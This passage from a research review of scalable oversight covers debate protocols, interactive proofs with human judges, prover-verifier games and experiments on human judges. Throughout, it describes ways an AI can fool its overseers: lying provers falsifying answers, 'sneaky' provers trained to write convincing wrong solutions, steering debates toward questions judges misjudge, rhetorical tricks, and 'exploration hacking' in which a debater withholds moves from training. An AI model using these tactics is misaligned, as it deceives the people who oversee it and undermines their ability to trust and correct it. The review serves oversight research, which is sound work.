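*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) had already connected this measure to checking, defining a closely related quantity as the smallest average number of queries a randomised verifier needs. Li and colleagues note that earlier work on combining functions gives the same bound of about ρᵈ when the questions at the bottom are independent. Their version adds the conversation with Alice, which does not help.

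### What the bound rules out

For delicate arguments, the bound requires checking almost everything. Suppose a correct proof has ten steps, each of which splits into ten more, and each of those into ten again, giving 1,000 claims at the bottom. If everything must hold, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time must make at least 900 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open whether a debate protocol needs stability. In this setting it does, unless the protocol checks almost the whole argument.

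The bound doesn't limit how much time people have to spend, though, because Bob's predictions of what they would say also count as queries. Li and colleagues point out that the 2023 pointing protocol would work here with only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to go through the whole tree. As a middle option, Bob could run the 174 random draws privately, predict the verdict each time and call on people only when he expects them to disagree with Alice. The debaters would then do far less work than exploring the whole tree, and people would still judge only one claim, provided that Bob predicts them well.

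The bound also doesn't answer UK AISI's question of whether Bob's strategy in prover-estimator debate has to be as large as the theorem allows, because it is a bound on the number of questions to the oracle and UK AISI was asking about Bob's own computation.

### Ways around it

Li and colleagues name two. One is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits of her computing power. In their proof, Bob can learn about the claims at the bottom only by asking the oracle or by listening to Alice, who may be lying. But a real Bob who is a copy of Alice might see directly which step of a proof is wrong. Barnes suggested something similar when she asked for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters know where a flaw would be.

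The other is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Shamir's theorem reaches PSPACE with a single prover because the judge can work with the computation's inner structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with people, since one would have to "read the code" behind their judgement, but they think a weaker relaxation might be enough. The second world in the proof can change people's answers in any pattern, whereas real judgements have some regularity. If a reviewer rejects one study for having no control group, she will probably reject others for the same reason. A protocol that could rely on such patterns would have fewer possible worlds to account for.

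Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in a machine-checkable language such as Lean, and to debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence. A computer can check a million delicate steps without asking anyone, so the bound on queries doesn't affect them. This works only if the delicate parts of an argument are also the formal ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an optimistic hope.

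Proofs from a single AI face a similar barrier and overcome it with similar assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume either that the computation tolerates some wrong answers or that the oracle has a simple algebraic form. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient protocol but keeps the first assumption. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) needs neither assumption, because in its protocol whoever answers a question also signs the answer cryptographically, so the AI can't invent answers. But if a person answers the questions, that person has to give and sign every answer the computation uses, which could mean 970,299 signatures in the three-level example.

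## Proofs from a single AI and prover-verifier games

Chen and colleagues looked for protocols with one AI because they doubt that developers can count on two AIs having equal abilities and one of them telling the truth. Without an opposing AI, the judge has to catch lies alone, which is hard when some steps of the computation consist of asking people.

### Why asking people breaks the classical proofs

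Suppose a program asks people 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A dishonest prover changes one answer and does the rest of the work correctly. Every later step follows from the prover's answers, so no mathematical check can expose the lie. The judge has to ask people the question whose answer the prover changed, and ten random questions would include it only 1% of the time.

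Classical proofs avoid this problem by making errors spread. In the protocol for the permanent, one false number forces Merlin to keep giving false numbers until Arthur can check one himself. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, gives a similar result for written proofs. A prover can take any proof that a polynomial-time judge could check and rewrite it as a longer text. A judge who reads a few randomly chosen bits of this text will reject a false claim at least half the time, and the number of bits stays the same however long the proof is.

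Both results depend on turning the computation into polynomials, which nobody can do with human judgement. A result "relativizes" if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle every computation that consults a black box. The reason is much the same as in the example of the 1,000 questions.

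### Delegating a computation

The protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008 can handle everything in such a program except the questions to people. It treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top:

1. The prover states the output.
2. For each layer, a polynomial encodes the values of all the gates. The claim about the output then becomes a claim about a sum over the gates in the layer below.
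3. The judge sends random numbers, and the prover's replies reduce this sum to a claim about the lower layer's polynomial at one random point. If the earlier claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too.
4. They repeat this for each layer. The polynomial at the bottom encodes the input, so the judge can calculate its value without help.

The judge never sees the layers between the input and the output. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the judge takes n + D steps for an input of n symbols and a circuit with D layers. If the input has a million symbols and the circuit has a trillion gates in 1,000 layers, that is about a million steps. The circuit must be regular enough to have a short description.

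### One prover and a robust outcome

Chen and colleagues extend this to programs that consult an oracle. The prover lists every question the program asks the oracle, along with the answer. Given the list, the rest of the program is an ordinary computation, which a single prover can prove correct. The judge spot-checks the answers.

Spot checks would miss a single false answer, so the theorems cover only programs that are ε-robust. A program is ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change which questions the program asks next, and wrong answers to those new questions also count toward this fraction.

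The cheapest version works like this:

1. The prover runs the program, lists all the questions and answers, and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list.
2. Using a method that Kilian published in 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the program outputs yes when it uses the answers on that list.
3. The judge picks a number of random entries proportional to 1/ε. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
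4. The judge puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The fingerprint commits the prover to a list of answers before the judge picks any entries to check. If more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, the judge will probably find a wrong one. Otherwise, the output is right because the program is robust. For example, if more than 1% of the answers are wrong, a judge who makes 299 checks will find a wrong one at least 95% of the time, whether the program asks a hundred thousand questions or ten million. As in refereed delegation, the fingerprint works only against cheaters with limited computing power.

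Another version works against cheaters with unlimited computing power. It uses an "interactive proof of proximity", in which the judge reads a few entries of a long list and rejects the list if it differs in many places from every list that would support the claim. The judge has to get these entries from the prover, who may lie about them, so the judge asks the oracle whether the answers are right. The prover uses the delegation protocol to show that the program asks the oracle those questions.

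When later questions depend on earlier answers, many slightly wrong lists might pass, and the prover could choose between them after learning which entries the judge wants to see. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum, a short code calculated from the list, for each level of questions. No two nearly right lists have the same checksum, so the prover can't switch lists.

The table compares these versions with a third, for oracles that are polynomials. It leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes a fixed chance of error. The program asks ℓ questions in d levels, and the questions in each level can depend on the answers from earlier levels.

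| Version | Condition | Queries to the oracle | Judge's time | Dishonest prover's power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cryptography | ε-robust program | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | unlimited |
| Fingerprint | ε-robust program | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | polynomial time |
| Polynomial oracle | low-degree oracle | 1 | n | polynomial time |

The honest prover needs only polynomial time in each case. Without cryptography, the judge's time can still be large. For a million questions, a circuit of 1,000 layers and an ε of 1%, the term εℓD is ten million steps. A computer can do these steps, and people only have to answer the queries.

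Random checks ignore how an argument fits together, so they are less efficient than a good opponent. In the earlier example with three levels of 99-way votes, all split 66 to 33, a lying prover has to falsify at least 4,913 of the 970,299 answers, or about 0.5%. Finding a false answer with 95% probability takes about 590 random checks, whereas Li and colleagues' debate needs 174 runs because Bob is more likely to draw the sub-claims that matter.

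The judge also has to trust that the program is robust. The proof uses this condition only when the claim is false, so if 50 of 99 papers support an assumption, an honest prover can still convince the judge. But if only 49 do, a dishonest prover who changes one answer will probably convince the judge too. Li and colleagues' sensitivity check would reject both provers.

### When the oracle is a polynomial

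If a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, the program doesn't have to be robust and one query is enough. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the program's questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers, then shows that the program outputs yes with those answers. The judge picks a random point u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle the question G(u).

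If even one answer on the list is wrong, F(u) differs from the oracle's reply at almost every u, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. Committing to a polynomial requires a stronger kind of fingerprint. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### Could human judgement meet either condition?

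Robustness is the more plausible condition. Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that a result means little if a few human errors can overturn it. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer protects against accidental mistakes, but it can make a liar's job easier. Suppose 1,000 conditions must all hold and one of them fails. If the program asks about each condition once, the prover has to falsify one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. If it asks five people about each condition, the prover may have to falsify only three answers in 5,000, or 0.06%. So a long argument in which every step must hold stays fragile however many people check each step. Robustness, like stability, requires pieces of evidence that can make up for one another.

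The judge also rejects the claim after a single mismatch, so an honest prover who mispredicts 1% of people's answers passes 299 checks only about 5% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, but then the program must tolerate more wrong answers. If the program tolerates 3% wrong answers, the judge needs about 600 checks to accept an honest prover and reject a liar, each with 95% probability.

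Human judgement is much further from being a polynomial. The judge's one query is at a random point, which is usually a numerical blend of many questions rather than an actual question, so nobody could answer it. The method suits databases better, because a standard formula turns any table into a low-degree polynomial. But someone the judge trusts still has to calculate the polynomial's value at the random point, and that value generally depends on every entry in the table.

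Chen and colleagues see this version as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate. If the protocol used a model of human judgement, it would check whether the prover's claims agree with the model, so the judge would have to trust that the model agrees with people.

### Prover-verifier games

The theorems above bound the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts these guarantees with those that bound only the average error over a range of tasks. The difference matters for judges that learn what to check.

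*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies whether two neural networks can discover a proof system by playing a game. The judge answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The prover sends the judge one message and earns a reward when the judge says yes, whatever the right answer is. So the two have the same goal when the right answer is yes and opposite goals when it is no.

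The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues considered eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits first and when the players see the question.

| Who commits first | When the players see the question | What happens at equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | after the judge commits | The players have a complete and sound proof system |
| Both at once | after both commit | They may have one, but the judge may also just ignore the prover |
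| The prover | after both commit | The prover's messages tell the judge nothing |
| Either, or both at once | before the judge commits | The judge fixes an answer to this question and learns nothing about checking |

The third row describes what Anil and colleagues call "flooding the zone". Suppose the right answer is yes half the time, and the prover's penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to yes. If the prover sends noise, the judge gives yes a probability of 50% every time and the penalty is always 1. If the prover's messages let the judge give yes 99% when it is right and 1% when it is wrong, the average penalty is about 3.3, so the prover does better by sending noise.

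When the judge commits first, the prover faces a fixed set of checks and can do no better than to give a valid proof whenever one exists. Knowing this, the judge chooses checks that only valid proofs can pass. Anil and colleagues prove that the game is in an equilibrium of this kind exactly when the proof system is complete and sound. Their proof that training reaches a good equilibrium covers only a very simple game in which the question is a single bit.

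Their main experiment used 10 × 10 images that each contained a small plus sign. The judge had to determine the plus sign's colour but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the plus sign's location, and the judge learned to check there. Anil and colleagues then froze the judge and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. They measured precision, the share of the judge's yes answers that were right. It was 1.0 in the first test and 0.99 in the second, while a judge trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 in both. These results suggest that the first judge is hard to fool but don't guarantee it, since an untried message might still succeed.

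### Maths solutions that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied this idea to language models at OpenAI. The models came from the GPT-4 family and solved grade-school maths problems with known answers. Each round of training had two stages:

1. A small judge learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
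2. A large prover learns to convince this judge. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", in which case it aims for a convincing right solution, or "sneaky", in which case it aims for a convincing wrong one.

The next round starts with a fresh judge, which also trains on the new solutions. Over the rounds, the sneaky solutions became more subtle. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 each. The right answer is three gallons, or $75 each.

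Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people solutions to judge, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four people who did no better than chance.

A prover trained only to get the right answer solved the most problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Late in training, its solutions were long and mostly unintelligible. When the prover was trained with the prover-verifier game instead, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the prover solved many more problems than that model had. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

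People also became worse at spotting sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Training worked when the judge had been pretrained with between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computing power as the prover. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A judge as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

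Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem like Anil and colleagues', for a judge that commits to a strategy first. But the theorem assumes that the prover can adopt any strategy, and no training method is guaranteed to find the equilibrium. Their evidence about people therefore shows only a tendency, measured on one kind of easy problem under time pressure. Training also requires known answers, which are missing in the cases where oversight is hardest.

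They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a readable proof. That might reduce the legibility tax, and it would avoid putting pressure on the reasoning itself, which they worried could teach a model to hide its intentions. Later research has moved towards fixed checkers, longer exchanges and human judges' mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies a person who reviews a trained model's answers and may make mistakes.

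### Models that prove their own answers

If the judge is a fixed program, the guarantee no longer depends on training. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed "self-proving models", which answer a question and then prove the answer to a judge whose checks people wrote in advance.

For example, suppose a model says that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. It can prove this by also giving the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The judge checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A dishonest model can't make a wrong answer pass these checks, however capable it is.

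According to Chen and colleagues, self-proving models have the usual soundness guarantee, but completeness holds only on average over a distribution of questions. The trained model may fail to prove some right answers, and its success rate has to be measured. The method works only for problems that already have interactive proofs, so it doesn't help with questions that only people can answer.

### Neural interactive proofs

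Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, keep a judge that learns but let it ask questions over several rounds. They show that Anil and colleagues' theorem no longer holds if the players can use a wider range of strategies. Their own game changes the players' objectives by scoring the judge on the question it handles worst. A judge that is wrong about one question in 1,000 has a low average error, but a prover could exploit that question every time.

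With this change, Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the players have a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the judge commits first. The worst case over all possible questions can't be measured during training. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error on enough examples is sufficient, but these don't always hold.

They tested several protocols on computer code. The judge had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the judge was the smaller GPT-4o mini. Every protocol did somewhat better than a judge trained alone. The best were the multi-round game with one prover and a version with two provers, which improved accuracy by around 11%.

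Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. The judge trained alone learned only from cases it had judged correctly, which reinforced its habit of rejecting programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, its accuracy rose considerably, while that of the protocols changed little. For every protocol, the correction also reduced the share of programs that the judge got wrong in all ten attempts.

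The experiments trained the judge on average error and left out some of the methods the theory calls for, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trained models. Hammond and Adam-Day say the work in its current form shouldn't be taken as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that these games train a powerful prover to mislead a weaker judge at least some of the time, and that the prover might also learn to manipulate people.

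## Whether people can stand in for the ideal judge

The protocols replace a hard question with easier ones, but somebody still has to answer the easier ones. For the theorems to apply to real people, four things must be true of them:

1. They answer single questions correctly, or make random errors that average out.
2. Their error rate doesn't depend on which questions the AI chooses to ask.
3. The way a debater presents a question doesn't change their answer.
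4. Each answer takes little time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues define a correct answer by people's judgements. If most people think a flawed study is sound, a debate over whether to keep it in a meta-analysis can end in keeping it and still be correct by the theorems' standard.

### When a debater picks the question

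Suppose a debate can end at any of 1,000 final questions, and people misjudge ten of them. If the protocol picks the question at random, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time. A dishonest debater who knows those ten questions and can steer the debate to one of them wins every time, no matter how often the debate is repeated.

Bob needs only one of the ten questions that people get wrong. Suppose an honest Alice's meta-analysis relies on 300 of the 1,000 questions, picked without regard to people's errors. There is a 97% chance that these include at least one of the ten. If they do, Bob names it in the pointing protocol, people wrongly reject Alice's answer to it, and she loses.

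How much room a debater has depends on who writes the final question and who picks it.

| Protocol | Who writes the final question | Who picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving debate | Alice | Bob |
| Pointing protocol | the program | Bob |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice | Alice |
| Debate with a sensitivity check | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Single-prover proof | the program | the judge, at random |

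A random draw stops a debater from steering the judge toward particular questions, but a dishonest Alice who writes the questions can still fill her argument with ones that people get wrong.

This can happen without any dishonest intent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect AI systems' mistakes to be more alike than human researchers' mistakes, since the systems share weights and training data. They doubt that existing protocols, including debate, can handle this, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error.

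### Allowing for errors nobody has found

A debate stands in for a full computation, M, that relies on people, H, to answer its questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates the claim that the debate shows what M would output with H's answers from the claim that this output is safe. M can compensate for random errors by using answers from more people, but if people are consistently wrong about something, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement.

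He proposes a weaker assumption: people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody knows which. The protocol then gives Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to people, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes.

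If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in an ε-fraction of the answers. In the example above, with ε at 1%, Bob can overwrite ten of the 1,000 answers. As with Chen and colleagues' robustness condition, an average over many answers survives these changes, but an argument that needs every answer to be correct does not.

Choosing μ is the harder problem. It could be the distribution of questions that people are normally asked, or the distribution that trained debaters ask them. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of normal questions and that people nearly always answer wrongly. The assumption would then be true of normal questions but useless in the debate. A developer can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but still has to assume that people answer most of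 those correctly.

Bob's rule is also far too large to write down. Irving's solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is for the developer to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and ask Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. Cliff still has to work out in advance which questions to mark, though, which is a weakness. Irving suggested building Cliff up as the debate moves down the tree, but didn't know how, because the same question can come up in different branches.

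Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally without correct answers to compare people's answers with. The reply gave two options. Where more time and expertise produce more accurate answers, a developer can use those as the standard. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. The second option bases a safety limit on whether the system still works, and the reply conceded that it "isn't amazing".

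A comparison in the same thread is less encouraging. It replaces people with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program ever stops, and the debate is about one program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob can mark every one of them even if the error rate across all questions is small. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without the oracle.

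### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the person a different job. Its reviewer questions a single AI and carries out the checks, and the theorems allow for slips. Each round has two bounds:

- q is the most likely a false claim is to pass the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly.
- c is the least likely the reviewer is to carry it out correctly.

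A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this bound after each passed check. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. Under the first theorem, the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI does. Under the second, if the claim is true and an honest AI gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, the reviewer accepts with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds, provided that enough evidence can build up in the time available.

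Together, the two theorems imply that adding rounds makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim less likely to pass. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that it meets 100 requirements. The organiser checks one at random in each round, so q is 99%. With δ at 5% and c at 90%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, and the chance of doing that many without a slip is below one in a trillion. If the organiser slips only once in 1,000 checks, 299 passed checks are enough, and a correct schedule passes at least 74% of the time, assuming that the AI always answers adequately.

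The bound c also has to hold at every point in the conversation, even against an AI that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check, so an average success rate doesn't establish it. The only test so far replaced the person with a second language model, which accepted deliberately wrong answers in 6% to 9% of runs.

Small checks aren't always easy, either. According to the same paper, Saunders and colleagues ran experiments in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Most debate protocols also end with a judge seeing only one step.

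### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a story that the judge couldn't, so they knew more than the judge, as in the 2018 experiment with digits. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where many of their errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

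*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the expert debaters. They argued over questions about science-fiction stories, and each generated 16 candidate arguments and used the best. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, which supports the central claim of debate. People judged better than models in every protocol tested. Many later studies nevertheless used models as judges, including *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), so they don't test the assumptions about people.

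Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the right answer only half the time and real assistants are right far more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used a tougher comparison, "open consultancy", in which people just talk to the model. In two experiments, people who got extra assistance did no better overall. The team also reanalysed earlier work in which simple protocols had seemed to succeed, and found that the human judges had probably helped by knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The team knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol with human judges beat open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

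People also come to a debate with opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). When a consultant argued against a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among mainstream judges it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though mainstream judges benefited more.

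*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study of this kind and had 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known technology, one true and one false. One pair concerned whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose between the statements before and after reading one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

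| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant improvements, but part of the gain for single judges comes from a low starting point. Final scores were 57.6% for debate, with about 90 people, and 48.8% for consultancy, with about 80. With groups this small, chance alone could produce that gap. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve judges' scores, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

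Confidence was a useful signal. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A developer could train on these verdicts alone, but that would help only on questions that make judges confident, and a debater might also learn to raise judges' confidence.

Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average cases. A trained debater could look for claims judges get wrong. They cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who call this "judge hacking" and suggest varied juries as a defence.

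### Rhetoric

The order and style of arguments shouldn't affect an ideal judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using the same facts. In most of the debates, one of the two also used a rhetorical trick:

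- returning to an early piece of information to anchor the judge's opinion
- a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two options
- professional jargon
- extra length

The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any one trick. Only 30% of judges could say which side was using a trick, and they were less likely to choose that side than the other judges were (48% compared with 63%).

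Liu and colleagues screened the manipulated debates before using them, keeping only those in which at least one of six language models changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. The result applies to rhetoric that had already worked on a simulated judge, and a debater in training would have the same chance to find out what works. But only one side used a trick in each debate. If both sides used tricks equally well, the effects might cancel out, leaving the judge with a longer and more confusing debate.

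Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so the difference may be due to those two being easier rather than to speaking order.

Kovařík and Carey proposed judging a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. By that standard, the truthful answer has to remain the more persuasive one after both sides have found the best way to present their case, so it is not enough for judges to do better than chance with ordinary debaters.

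### Persuasion without an opponent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how well models persuade people when nobody argues back. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model or a human persuader, without being told which.

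Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the policies under discussion and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

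The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

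These conversations differ from a debate in several ways. Policy opinions have no correct answer to measure verdicts against, and people had no reward for getting anything right. Debate protocols limit the length of messages, which removes the source of the AI's lead. They also include an opponent who can challenge false claims, and because both debaters are AI systems, being more persuasive than a person gives neither an advantage over the other. If the judge follows the rule that one refuted point decides the debate, a debater who makes 37 claims loses if the opponent refutes any one of them.

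The results are more worrying for steps where the judge hears only one side. In prover-estimator debate, a copy of Alice supplies the evidence for the last sub-claim and nobody argues against it. A length limit would help there, but the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the best human debaters after coaching. Since people couldn't recognise false claims on their own, the protocol would need another way to check that evidence.

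Waiting may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who gives a verdict immediately after reading does so when the effect is largest.

### The price of a verdict

Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for a session that they expected to take 15 minutes. It covered one debate, a practice round and some questionnaires. At that rate, the 174 runs that Li and colleagues' protocol needed for one question, in the three-level example with 99 papers, would cost about $780 and take about 43 hours of human time.

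That assumes perfect judges. If judges misjudge a fraction e of final claims at random, an honest Alice loses a fraction e of the runs. A lying Alice loses e + 0.017 × (1 − 2e), because 1.7% of her runs end at a false claim. As e grows, the two rates move closer together and it takes more runs to tell them apart. The table shows roughly how many runs keep the chance of each kind of wrong verdict at 5%.

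| Judges' accuracy on final claims | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses | Runs needed | Cost at $4.50 per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 660 | $3,000 |
| 95% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 2,500 | $11,000 |
| 90% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 5,500 | $25,000 |
| 57.6% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 390,000 | $1.8 million |

The last row uses the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' single judges, who judged whole debates. A final claim should be easier and quicker to judge, so the real figures may be much lower, especially if Bob can predict most of the verdicts. But the calculation works only if the judges' errors are random.

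## Whether trained models play the strategies the theorems assume

Even with reliable judges, the guarantees hold only if the debaters play well. The theorems prove that an honest winning strategy exists, but the models still have to learn it in training. Mathematicians have known for more than a century that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody knows which is true, let alone how to play perfectly.

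Developers would train debaters by reinforcement learning. The model plays many debates, and each update makes the moves that earned high rewards more likely. This process can fail to reach the honest strategy for several reasons, even in a protocol where honesty is a dominant strategy.

Training can only reinforce what the model tries. Suppose that on some hard question a model finds a sound argument for the right answer once in 10,000 debates, and that a misleading argument for the wrong answer wins 5% of debates. Over 1,000 debates, the misleading argument wins about 50 times, and the sound one has about a 90% chance of never appearing. A capable model might also hold back on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, discuss "exploration hacking", in which a debater avoids a high-scoring move so that training won't reinforce it. For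 example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about.

Training also stops short of an exact equilibrium, and the theorem about prover-estimator debate applies only if the gap is small. In the five-level example, Alice must not be able to gain more than about 0.0003 by changing strategy. If her reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, it takes about 100,000 debates to measure one strategy's average reward with a standard error that small.

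The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so they share blind spots. If the model has learned a false statistical rule, Alice will use it, Bob will accept it, and training will reward the argument.

An honest debater may also have to predict people's answers very accurately. In most training debates, though, a model would stand in for the people, so the debaters would learn to predict the model's answers, including mistakes that people wouldn't make.

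Finally, some true answers may have no argument that breaks into checkable parts, as with the model that learned to spot a rare disease from scans, and in those cases longer training won't help an honest debater find one.

### Debates between models that haven't trained for it

Most experiments prompt existing models to debate and measure how often the judge is right. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this for nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, so most but not all were weaker than the debaters.

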